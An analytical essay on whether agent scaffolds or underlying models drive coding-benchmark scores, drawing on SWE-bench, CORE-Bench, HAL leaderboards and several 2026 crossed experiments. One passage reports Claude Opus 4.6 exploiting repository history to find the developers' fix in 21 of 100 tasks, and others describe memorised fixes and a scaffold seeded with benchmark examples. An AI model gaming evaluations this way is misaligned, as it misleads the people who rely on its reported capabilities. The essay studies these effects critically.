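The last figure, 55.4%, has the weakest support. Zhang and colleagues use it to argue that the scaffold matters more than the model, and credit it to Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents. As of late 2026, Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at Scale's 45.9% and gives 55.4% for a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, in a table of self-reported company scores. The match may be a coincidence, but 55.4% is also more than five points above the other result for Claude Code and nearly four above what Anthropic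 reported, so it is safer not to base an argument on it.

Without it, the gap shrinks from 9.5 points to between four and six. Joobandi attributes the differences to the design of the agents, particularly Auggie's index of the codebase, which helps it find code that a text search would miss. This is hard to accept as an explanation of the lead over Scale's score, because the model did as well in CAIS's run with Terminus-2, which has no index, as it did in Auggie. SWE-agent, which was designed around a model from 2023, may now hold newer models back, or the two runs may have differed in some other setting. The three products' scores are also within about two points of each other, which is less than the ±3.6 margin Scale gives for a single score.

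Agents may also have looked up some answers. The standard task containers included the project's full history, which contains the developers' fix. According to Morph, one user found that Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this history in 21 of 100 tasks when run in mini-SWE-agent. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub, so its 51.4% is probably the most trustworthy of the higher scores.

Scores from two minimal scaffolds aren't necessarily comparable either. On Scale's leaderboard, which used mini-SWE-agent for its newer entries, GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.6 by 59.1% to 51.9%. CAIS found the reverse using Terminus-2, with Claude at 56.7% and GPT-5.4 at 50.5%. Both scaffolds offer only a command line. Access to project history could have contributed to the difference. The time limit could have too, since CAIS stopped each task after 100 minutes and GPT-5.4 was reasoning at its highest setting.

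CAIS also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, where GPT-5.4 scored four points higher than in Terminus-2 and its smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, scored almost 15 points higher. For GPT-5 the gap was 25 points. A comparison in Terminus-2 therefore favours Claude models over OpenAI's, at least relative to what users of Codex would see.

Limits on cost and turns also affect scores. Scale first reported 23.3% for GPT-5 and now lists it at 41.8%. Much of that rise is probably because some of Scale's runs had a cost cap and a 50-turn limit, while others had no cost cap and a 250-turn limit.

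### How much of the rise belongs to the models

Headline SWE-bench scores rose from 1.96% for Claude 2 in 2023 to 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 in 2026. Some of that increase did not come from better models. GPT-4 Turbo went from 1.31% to 12.47% on the full benchmark only because Yang and colleagues ran it in SWE-agent. Easier tasks account for a little more of the increase. The same model in the same scaffold scored 18.0% on SWE-bench Lite, and GPT-4o in SWE-agent scored about five points higher on SWE-bench Verified than on Lite.

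Most of the later rise came from the models. Agents with only a command line solved 11.0% of Lite with GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 and 97.0% of Verified with Claude Opus 5 in 2026. The difference of about five points between the task sets explains very little of this gain. Vals AI's results allow a closer comparison because they use the same 500 tasks and mini-SWE-agent throughout. Claude Opus rose from 76.4% in version 4.5 to 78.2%, 82.0% and 88.6% in the next three versions, and then to 97.0% in version 5.

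The change of setting contributed more than the eight points it gave GPT-4 Turbo. With the 2023 prompts, even a perfect programmer would have seen all the necessary files in only a quarter of the tasks, and could hardly have scored 97%. The models improved, but the improvement would not have appeared in the score without an agent or a much longer prompt.

For the same reason, the size of a model's improvement depends on the setup used to measure it. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score rose by 13 points with the project in the prompt, 16 in Agentless and 28 in the OpenHands agent. The gain was largest in OpenHands, probably because the newer model was also better at using tools, which doesn't help when it only writes a patch.

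Scores from before and after a scaffold change still can't be compared directly. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the organization reran the key models and removed the older results from its default chart. A chart combining the two versions would have shown a jump that didn't come from new models.

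### SWE-bench Verified in late 2026

The benchmark is no longer much use for comparing the best models. Vals AI archived it in September 2026, when the top seven models scored between 95.0% and 97.0%. Differences of that size are mostly noise on 500 tasks, and a better scaffold has little room left to raise scores.

OpenAI had already stopped reporting scores in February. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve reliably. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, one issue is a request for a tool to read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution that calls the function something else fails.

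That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, which is more than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated. OpenAI considered these tasks extremely difficult or impossible. Yet Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in the whole benchmark, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82. Either the audit was too pessimistic, or the model could guess what the tests required, or it had seen the answers.

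There is good evidence that earlier models had seen some of the SWE-bench tasks. Given part of the Django issue about usernames, GPT-5.2 produced the developers' exact fix without access to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recalled other fixes in detail. OpenAI did not measure how many points this adds, and a model that remembers a fix may also be able to work it out. But this recall means that even with mini-SWE-agent, where the tasks and scaffold are held fixed, scores have risen partly because models remember more.

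OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers. Scale has since released a second version with 642 checked tasks. Epoch AI still publishes results for SWE-bench Verified, under the label "Flawed".

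## CORE-Bench and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard: one model, two scaffolds, very different scores

Better models account for most of the later rise in SWE-bench Verified scores. But on CORE-Bench, which the best agents have also nearly solved, one model's score rose by 36 points in about a week because a researcher ran it in a different scaffold.

### Reproducing a paper from its code and data

In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to answer questions about the results. The papers come from computer science, social science and medicine. The hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, has 45 tasks and gives the agent no setup files or instructions beyond the authors' README. About half the tasks use Python and half use R. One task asks which group of patients had the highest median on a measure of heart shape. To answer, the agent has to find the right script,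 install its libraries, get it to run, and pick the correct figure out of the output.

Direct output makes little sense for CORE-Bench Hard, because a model that can't run the code can only guess the answers. Every score on the benchmark therefore depends on some scaffold.

### A score that nearly doubled

In November 2025, the Princeton University team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench using CORE-Agent, a scaffold the team had built for the benchmark. The model solved 42% of the tasks, a lower score than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.1. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, where it solved 78%. HAL's *Claude Code* page lists a cost of $87 for Opus 4.5 in that scaffold, and its *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists $169 for CORE-Agent.

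The team's announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, compares four Claude models in both scaffolds. For models that HAL ran at two reasoning settings in CORE-Agent, the table gives the higher score.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
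| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |

Opus 4.1 fell from first to last. But each score comes from a single run, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 10 points, so Opus 4.1's loss of four tasks could be chance. Opus 4.5's gain is almost four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance.

The HAL team then checked the Claude Code run by hand. The grader had rejected correct answers on eight tasks, either over a tiny rounding difference or because the question allowed a reading the team had not expected. The team also removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. These corrections raised the score to 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved. Nobody had noticed the errors earlier because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new, and few got far enough to encounter them.

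The fair comparison is between the uncorrected scores, 42% with CORE-Agent and 78% with Claude Code. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives a hand-corrected score, 95%, only for the Claude Code run, so the difference between 42% and 95% is not due to the scaffold alone. The same corrections could have raised the CORE-Agent score to about 61% at most.

"Solved" also needs some qualification. The benchmark includes only code that runs in under 45 minutes, and it requires only a few results from each paper. *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, the June 2026 follow-up by members of the same team, found further faults. In 20 tasks, the agent could get the answer without reproducing anything. One question, for example, required the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting library's default colour order. The team removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10 to produce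 CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. The top five agents still scored between 97% and 100% on it, so the conclusion that agents can do these tasks seems sound.

### The gap on the corrected benchmark

The follow-up ran each of three models in three scaffolds: CORE-Agent, the open-source OpenCode, and the model developer's own tool (Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex CLI for GPT-5.4).

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Maker's product |
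|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

The gap between scaffolds for Opus 4.5 had almost disappeared. Claude Code now led CORE-Agent by three tasks out of 39, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study doesn't explain why the gap shrank, and both the tasks and the grading had changed. Any account that cites Opus 4.5 as proof that a scaffold can double a score is incomplete without this later result.

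GPT-5.4 did show a large gap, solving 20 tasks in CORE-Agent and 37 in Codex CLI. Opus 4.6 went from 39 in CORE-Agent to 36 in its own maker's product, so GPT-5.4 gained 51 percentage points more from the switch. If the two makers' products count as one scaffold, Zhang and colleagues' variance formula attributes 20% of the variation in this table to the model, 21% to the scaffold and 59% to the interaction between them. Most of the interaction comes from GPT-5.4's low score in CORE-Agent.

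The scaffolds ran under different conditions. CORE-Agent had five hours for each task and one retry, while the others had 45 minutes and three retries. Five of Claude Code's seven failures were timeouts, so Opus 4.6 might have matched its perfect CORE-Agent score there with more time. The reasoning settings also differed between some runs.

Even a scaffold's name may not identify it well enough, because different versions can produce different scores. With GPT-5.1, Codex CLI version 0.122 was about 40% more accurate than version 0.130.0, in which the model ran a third fewer commands and wrote a quarter as much output.

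### What changed inside the runs

One task shows how a model and a scaffold can interact. The agent has to run a program that trains a classifier and report the classifier's accuracy on a standard measure. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data folder were broken. GPT-5.4 found the folder empty, searched the web for the paper's published results, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 had the same broken links, but worked out that they pointed to another run's folder, replaced them, and got the right answer.

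In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 had the data, but the program crashed because a file path was too long for a component it used. The model found the cause, changed one setting and solved the task. So it repaired a difficult fault in this scaffold but gave up on a simpler one in the other. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 also fixed the path problem and computed the right value, but it ran out of time before submitting.

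This is why the study calls the two effects "not cleanly separable". The broken links caused the model to fail a task only when it didn't repair them, so CORE-Agent doesn't add or subtract a fixed number of points. The example also shows that part of GPT-5.4's low score came from a fault in the test setup, which reveals little about CORE-Agent's design.

To look for wider patterns, the study had a language model classify the records of 390 runs. Agents succeeded in 95% of the runs where they found the cause of an error in the paper's code and fixed it directly, and in 68% of the runs where they abandoned the code and wrote their own version. Agents in Codex CLI made direct fixes in 82% of runs, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent.

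The gap was just as large on the 26 tasks where both approaches appeared. This rules out differences between tasks as the explanation, such as agents rewriting mainly when a task is hard. However, a weaker model may both rewrite more and fail more, which could still make rewriting look worse than it is.

Agents also differed in how they read the results. Many answers appear in a figure, but an agent can often get the same number from the program's text output. Opus 4.5 took its answer from an image in 3% of runs in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent. For Opus 4.6, the share was 3% in Claude Code and 31% in CORE-Agent. For GPT-5.4, it was 1% in Codex CLI and 56% in CORE-Agent.

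Answers the agent read from an image were correct 93% of the time when the original code had run cleanly. Reading an image was much less accurate as a fallback, with 47% of answers correct when the agent had abandoned the original code and 60% when it had given up on running anything.

The study concludes that such fallbacks explain most of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy. Its other results only partly support this. Opus 4.5 read images more often than GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent and still scored 31 points higher. The study's list of causes attributes only five of CORE-Agent's 26 failures to an image or web fallback, and 14 to a wrong metric or calculation. Some of those 14 may have begun with a rewrite, but the list doesn't show how many.

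Equal scores can also come from different failures. Opus 4.5 failed seven tasks in CORE-Agent and seven in OpenCode, with only one in common. This small overlap is weak evidence that the scaffold decides which tasks a model can solve, because two runs that each failed seven tasks at random would also share only one on average. The causes of failure are better evidence, since across all three models OpenCode's failures were mostly timeouts and missing software, while CORE-Agent's were mostly wrong calculations.

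### Are models and scaffolds tuned to each other?

The HAL team offered two possible reasons for Opus 4.5's much higher score with Claude Code. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in its own product, as Gundlach and colleagues also suspect. Alternatively, CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may have begun to hinder stronger ones.

The second explanation does not fit the later results well. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5 and solved every task with CORE-Agent. HAL's general scaffold also lacks CORE-Agent's special instructions, and Opus 4.5 scored only 33% with that scaffold on the original benchmark.

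The tuning hypothesis has more support, since all three models scored 8 to 10 points higher in their maker's product than in OpenCode. But that gap is only three or four tasks per model, and OpenCode may instead be slower at installing software. Tuning also can't explain most of GPT-5.4's trouble with CORE-Agent, because the model scored 33 points higher in OpenCode, which OpenAI didn't build either. The study can't settle the question because it didn't run either company's models in the other's product.

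HAL's designers had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely coupled, so that a standard scaffold would suit all models equally well. If the tuning hypothesis is right, that assumption no longer holds. Companies that build agents on other firms' models could also find that a new model does worse in their scaffold, even if it does better in its maker's scaffold.

### A general scaffold and a specialised one

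Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), report 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, including CORE-Bench, at a cost of about $40,000. On some benchmarks they ran each model twice, once in a scaffold built for that kind of task and once in the HAL Generalist Agent, which uses the same tools and prompts on every benchmark and acts by writing and running Python code. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The generalist agent was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons.

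SWE-bench Verified Mini is a random set of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and its specialised scaffold is SWE-agent. HAL's pages for *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* and *GPT-5 Medium (August 2025)* give these results:

| Model | SWE-agent | Cost | General scaffold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | $506 | 34% | $128 |
| GPT-5 | 46% | $163 | 12% | $58 |

Both models gained exactly 34 points, or 17 tasks, from SWE-agent, so there is no interaction between these two models and these scaffolds. Claude leads by 22 points with either scaffold, so the choice doesn't affect which model ranks higher. However, GPT-5 fixes almost four times as many bugs with SWE-agent as it does with the other scaffold.

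The general scaffold seems to be unusually bad at this kind of task. On the full *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, o3, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini at high reasoning each scored between 0% and 2% in one scaffold and between 44% and 50% in the other. Since SWE-agent scored higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons, nearly all of those low scores must come from the general scaffold. o3 solved nothing in a run that cost $586, so the agent did a lot of work and may have been failing at something other than programming, such as using the tools or submitting its patch.

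Results from mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, suggest the same thing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 70.6% of the full SWE-bench Verified with it, according to klieret (2025), a member of its development team. The SWE-bench (2025) team found that GPT-5 did about as well with mini-SWE-agent as Claude Sonnet 4, which had solved 65%. Without specialised tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both did far better than in HAL's general scaffold, although the task sets differ.

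On GAIA, the set of assistant tasks that Starace also used, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 75% with the same general scaffold and only 31% with one built for web research. A general scaffold can therefore be a weak baseline on one benchmark and a strong one on another.

A specialised scaffold can also raise scores unfairly. Kapoor and colleagues searched the run records and found that the scaffold for an airline customer-service benchmark contained examples from the benchmark itself, and they dropped its results.

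### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

Gundlach and colleagues used HAL's public results to compare the influence of models and scaffolds. They fitted a regression of this form, in which $p$ is the share of tasks solved:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_{\text{benchmark}}+\beta\ln(\text{cost})+\gamma+\varepsilon$$

The left side is the logit of the score, which gives more weight to gains near 0% or 100%. A rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. The constant $\alpha$ accounts for some benchmarks being harder than others, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. They first left out $\gamma$, and the benchmark and cost explained about 52% of the variation, adjusted for the number of variables. They then let $\gamma$ be a separate constant for each model, and afterwards for each scaffold. The scaffold constants improved the fit more than the model constants.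 Adding both in turn gave similar results in either order.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The regression holds cost fixed, so a model gets no credit for better performance that comes with a higher price. The regression also favors scaffolds, because most of them appear on only one benchmark and get a constant fitted to that benchmark alone. Each model gets a single constant across all benchmarks, which can't reflect that it is good at web research but bad at fixing bugs.

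A weak baseline raises the scaffold's share further. In the table for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 above, the scaffold accounts for 70% of the variance and the model for 30%. Replacing the general scaffold with mini-SWE-agent, which scores 70.6% with Claude and roughly 65% with GPT-5, cuts the scaffold's share to about 31% and raises the model's to 51%. This calculation is rough because it mixes two task sets. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results are relative to one baseline and that specialised scaffolds may overfit their benchmarks.

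They also report that, in the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold can match the general one's accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. By comparison, they estimate that progress in AI generally makes a given level of performance ten times cheaper each year. The saving comes from being able to use a cheaper model, since the specialised scaffold usually cost more than the general one when both ran the same model. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 24% of tasks in SWE-agent for $4.72, while GPT-5 solved 12% in the general scaffold for $58.

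Sometimes the cheaper setup has little or no agent scaffolding. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, HAL's home page, lists two entries tied for first at 9.2% on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems. One is o3 in a scaffold with tools, which cost $111. The other is o4-mini in a setup called Zero Shot, apparently a form of direct output, which cost $1.74.

For anyone choosing between models, the effect on rankings matters more than the share of variance. Gundlach and colleagues measured it with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models:

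$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in reverse order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A τ of 1 means two scaffolds rank the models identically, and −1 means they rank them in reverse order. The rankings were largely stable on SciCode. On GAIA, τ was only 0.17, so two models had about a 58% chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed. The correlation between CORE-Agent and Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard was negative, but HAL has run only four models in Claude Code, the ones in the first table above.

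Kapoor and colleagues describe substantial reordering on most benchmarks in their main text, but in their appendix they describe most rankings as moderately well preserved. Both descriptions could fit the same numbers, since a τ of 0.5 means that a quarter of the pairs of models change places. Noise must also cause some of the changes. They could afford only one run for most combinations, and on a benchmark of 45 or 50 tasks, two models of similar ability will often swap places from one run to the next.

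Changing the scaffold did not always change the models' ranking. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, a scaffold that lets models debug their own programs made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. Gundlach and colleagues count about as many scaffold changes that helped every model as changes that helped some and hurt others. HAL's results show that the scaffold can matter more than the choice of model, but not that it usually does. Some controlled experiments have found that the model matters more.

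## Experiments that cross several models with several scaffolds

HAL's results don't settle whether scaffolds generally matter more than models. A crossed experiment, which runs every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, suits the question better. The scores form a grid in which each column shows how one model's score changes with the scaffold, and each row compares the models in one scaffold. If the gaps between models differ from row to row, the model and scaffold interact.

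Several groups ran experiments in 2026 that crossed models with scaffolds, and their results conflict. In one, the scaffold appeared to matter almost eight times as much as the model. In another, changing the scaffold altered about as many outcomes as rerunning the same scaffold.

### Three similar models in three purpose-built scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using three scaffolds they built. The basic scaffold keeps the whole conversation, describes every tool at length and never retries a tool that fails. The improved one summarises older steps, offers fewer tools and retries after temporary failures. The full one adds a self-check at every step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier checkpoint. Each score below is a percentage averaged over two runs.

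| Scaffold | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across scaffolds | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

GLM-5.1 averages 58.2, and its three scores are 5.7 below, 1.7 below and 7.3 above that average. Their variance, the mean of the squared distances, is 29.56. The three variances in the bottom row average 18.48, and the three in the last column average 2.37. Dividing 18.48 by 2.37 gives the ratio of 7.8 that Zhang and colleagues report.

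This ratio differs from the three-part split that they also propose. The split compares averages: the models average 58.2, 59.0 and 57.2, while the scaffolds average 53.2, 58.0 and 63.2. That gives a model part of 0.56 and a scaffold part of 16.67, and leaves 1.81 for the interaction. The ratio counts the interaction on both sides:

$$\frac{16.67+1.81}{0.56+1.81}=\frac{18.48}{2.37}=7.8$$

As shares of the total, the scaffold accounts for 88%, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%.

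The scaffold effect looks real. All three models improved at both steps, gaining an average of ten points from the basic scaffold to the full one. Runs with the full scaffold cost only about 10% more.

The rank reversals are much weaker evidence. Three pairs of models and three pairs of scaffolds make nine comparisons, and the order of the models reverses in six of them, two for each pair of models. GLM-5.1 trails GPT-5.4 in the basic and improved scaffolds but leads in the full one. GLM-5.1 leads Kimi K2.6 by 0.5 points in the basic scaffold, trails by 2.5 in the improved one and leads by 5.0 in the full one. GPT-5.4 leads Kimi K2.6 by 3.0 points in the basic and full scaffolds but trails by 0.5 in the improved one.

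Six reversals is the most a grid of this size can have, because at least two of the three scaffolds must agree on which of any two models is ahead. But if the models were equally good and their order in each scaffold were random, six reversals would occur 47% of the time. Two of the six would disappear if GPT-5.4 had solved two more of its 200 trials in the improved scaffold. With 200 independent trials, a score near 58% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and eight of the nine leads of one model over another are smaller than that.

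Zhang and colleagues also chose models with similar scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). That fits their claim, which covers only models of comparable ability, but it makes the variation between models small from the start. Adding a hypothetical fourth model that scores 15 points below average in every scaffold would cut the ratio from 7.8 to 0.4, with the scaffolds unchanged.

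### How much a score changes when nothing else does

The standard error of 3.5 points overstates the uncertainty when comparing models on the same tasks, because an easy set of tasks raises all their scores. How much scores change when an identical setup runs again matters more. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. A setup's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation across runs was above 1.5 points even with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero.

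Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured run-to-run noise on individual tasks. They call it a flip when a task's outcome differs between two runs. When they reran an unchanged setup, a median of 13% of outcomes flipped on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On 445 mostly easier tasks, the rate was 6% to 8% for one model and 13% for another.

The flip rate gives a rough standard error for the difference between two setups. If a task succeeds with probability $p$, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance of one outcome. For $n$ tasks, $k$ runs of each setup and a flip rate of $f$, noise alone therefore produces a standard error of about

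$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{nk}}$$

The standard error of the difference between two scores is 5.4 points with 45 tasks, one run each and a flip rate of 13%. It is 1.3 points with 445 tasks and a flip rate of 8%. For the grid by Zhang and colleagues, which has 100 tasks and two runs, it is between 1.7 and 2.5 points. Only GLM-5.1's five-point lead over Kimi K2.6 in the full scaffold is at least about twice that size.

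However, their own two runs differ by at most one point in all nine combinations. At flip rates of 6% to 13%, agreement this close would happen at most about once in a thousand tries. Either these setups are unusually repeatable, in which case more of the reversals are real for these 100 tasks, or the two runs were not fully independent.

A single run can also make a scaffold look better than it is. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each of three scaffolds on the 445 tasks. In the first run, the scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a gap that stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

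### Finished scaffolds usually score about the same

Liu and Han at Shandong University compared scaffolds that people use in practice. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks, and four of the models on the larger set as well. The table shows the differences on the larger set in percentage points, with 90% intervals.

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
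|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to +1.1) | +2.9 (−0.3 to +6.1) | +4.7 (+1.6 to +7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) | +7.9 (+4.8 to +10.9) | +9.2 (+6.1 to +12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 (0.0 to +3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to +1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.9) | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to +1.2) |

For eight of the twelve differences, the interval rules out a gap of more than five points. Averaged over the four models, the scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points (−0.9 to +1.2), although Claude Code is a full product and mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line.

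On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold flipped 13% of outcomes, the same as a rerun, while changing the model flipped 26%. The scaffold flips mostly cancelled out, and averaged over the seven models, no two scaffolds differed by more than 1.5 points. Equal flip rates alone would not rule out a scaffold effect, because the flips could all favour one scaffold.

There were two clear exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B did eight to nine points worse in OpenCode than in the other scaffolds on the larger set. OpenCode limited each response to about 32,000 tokens and did not ask the model to continue when it hit the limit. This ended 34 trials, 33 of which failed. Claude Code also cut off responses in 52 trials but nearly always told the model to continue. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit to 131,000 tokens on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 trials. This suggests the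 limit was part of the cause, but the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.076).

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a gap of 14 percentage points (7 to 23). On the larger set, the two scaffolds were less than two points apart. So a scaffold's advantage with one model may not carry over to another model, or even to easier tasks with the same model.

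Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models on the 642 tasks of the revised benchmark, using the scaffolds mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6%, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. Inkling, the weakest of the three, scored 91.6% in OpenCode but only 84.1% in Pi, a difference of 7.5 points (95% interval 4.7 to 10.2). GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved nearly every task, so their scores had less room to vary between scaffolds than Inkling's did.

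In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested whether a model does better in its maker's scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each ran in their maker's scaffold and in a neutral one called deepagents, with two attempts at each of 80 tasks that had never been public or were published after the models' training. Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in its maker's scaffold than in deepagents (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5), and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher (−4.4 to +6.9). These results don't support the usual assumption that the maker's scaffold is better, but the intervals are too wide to show that the scaffolds are equal.

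The average for Opus 4.8 combines two opposite results. The maker's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks from real software projects and 23.7 points ahead on 19 contest problems. These results nearly cancel when weighted by the number of tasks. A test of whether the effect depends on the type of task gave p = 0.003, but Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the data. The 80 tasks also overrepresent those on which the two makers' systems had disagreed in an earlier round. The difference could matter a lot to someone who mainly solves self-contained problems, so it should be tested again on more than 19 such problems.

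In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. Scores differed between scaffolds by at most two points for Qwen 3.6 Plus and eight for MiniMax M2.5 (95% interval 0 to 18). With 50 tasks and one run, a ten-point effect could easily be missed. They also gave all three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt, which removed one of the usual differences between finished scaffolds.

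The choice of finished scaffold sometimes affects how well weaker models do. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of requests, each building on the code left by the last. Three scaffolds with more tools than mini-SWE-agent lowered the share of completed chains by up to 29 percentage points compared with it. Five of the twelve pairings of model and scaffold did clearly worse than mini-SWE-agent, including all three with GLM-5.3-Flash. The same model had shown no clear difference between scaffolds in Liu and Han's tests, which used single bug fixes. A small increase in mistakes can do more harm over a chain, because one broken feature makes the whole chain fail.

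*Pairing Matters* (2026) reports even larger effects. It tested 18 pairings of lightweight models and scaffolds and found that changing the scaffold changed a single model's success rate by up to 44 points. No scaffold was best for every model. By contrast, *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) found similar averages across several models, with 33.0% for OpenCode, 32.8% for Claude Code and 28.5% for Codex. Individual pairings ranged from 17.8% to 49.7%, so the differences between scaffold averages account for only a small part of the range.

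### Why the grids disagree

Applying the formula used by Zhang and colleagues to the other grids makes them easier to compare. The table includes the finite element study by Hamdi and colleagues, whose three settings were direct output, SimpleAgent and OpenHands. For Liu and Han's study, the table uses the 45 hardest tasks.

| Grid | Range of model averages | Range of scaffold averages | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
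|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57–59% | 53–63% | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Dan and colleagues | 89–97% | 92–95% | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Liu and Han | 26–82% | 48–50% | 96% | under 1% | 4% |
| Hamdi and colleagues | 48–83% | 59–70% | 74% | 10% | 16% |

The choice of models explains much of the disagreement. Hamdi and colleagues found about the same average gap between settings as Zhang and colleagues, ten or eleven points, but the scaffold's share was only 10% because Hamdi's models differed much more. So none of these percentages applies to coding agents in general.

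Dan and colleagues report much smaller percentages for their own grid: 32% for the task, 2.7% for the model, 0.3% for the scaffold and 0.4% for the interaction. They split the variance of individual pass-or-fail outcomes, and the remaining 65% is variation between runs of the same task. The shares in the table exclude the task and this remainder. On their scale, the ten-point improvement that Zhang and colleagues measured would explain only about 0.7% of the variance, so a share of 0.3% is less negligible than it sounds.

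Scaffold averages still differed by ten points in Zhang and colleagues' grid and by less than two in Liu and Han's. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left useful features out of their basic scaffold, while Liu and Han used finished software. This may not explain the gap, because mini-SWE-agent also lacks summaries, self-checks and checkpoints, yet it performed about as well as Claude Code.

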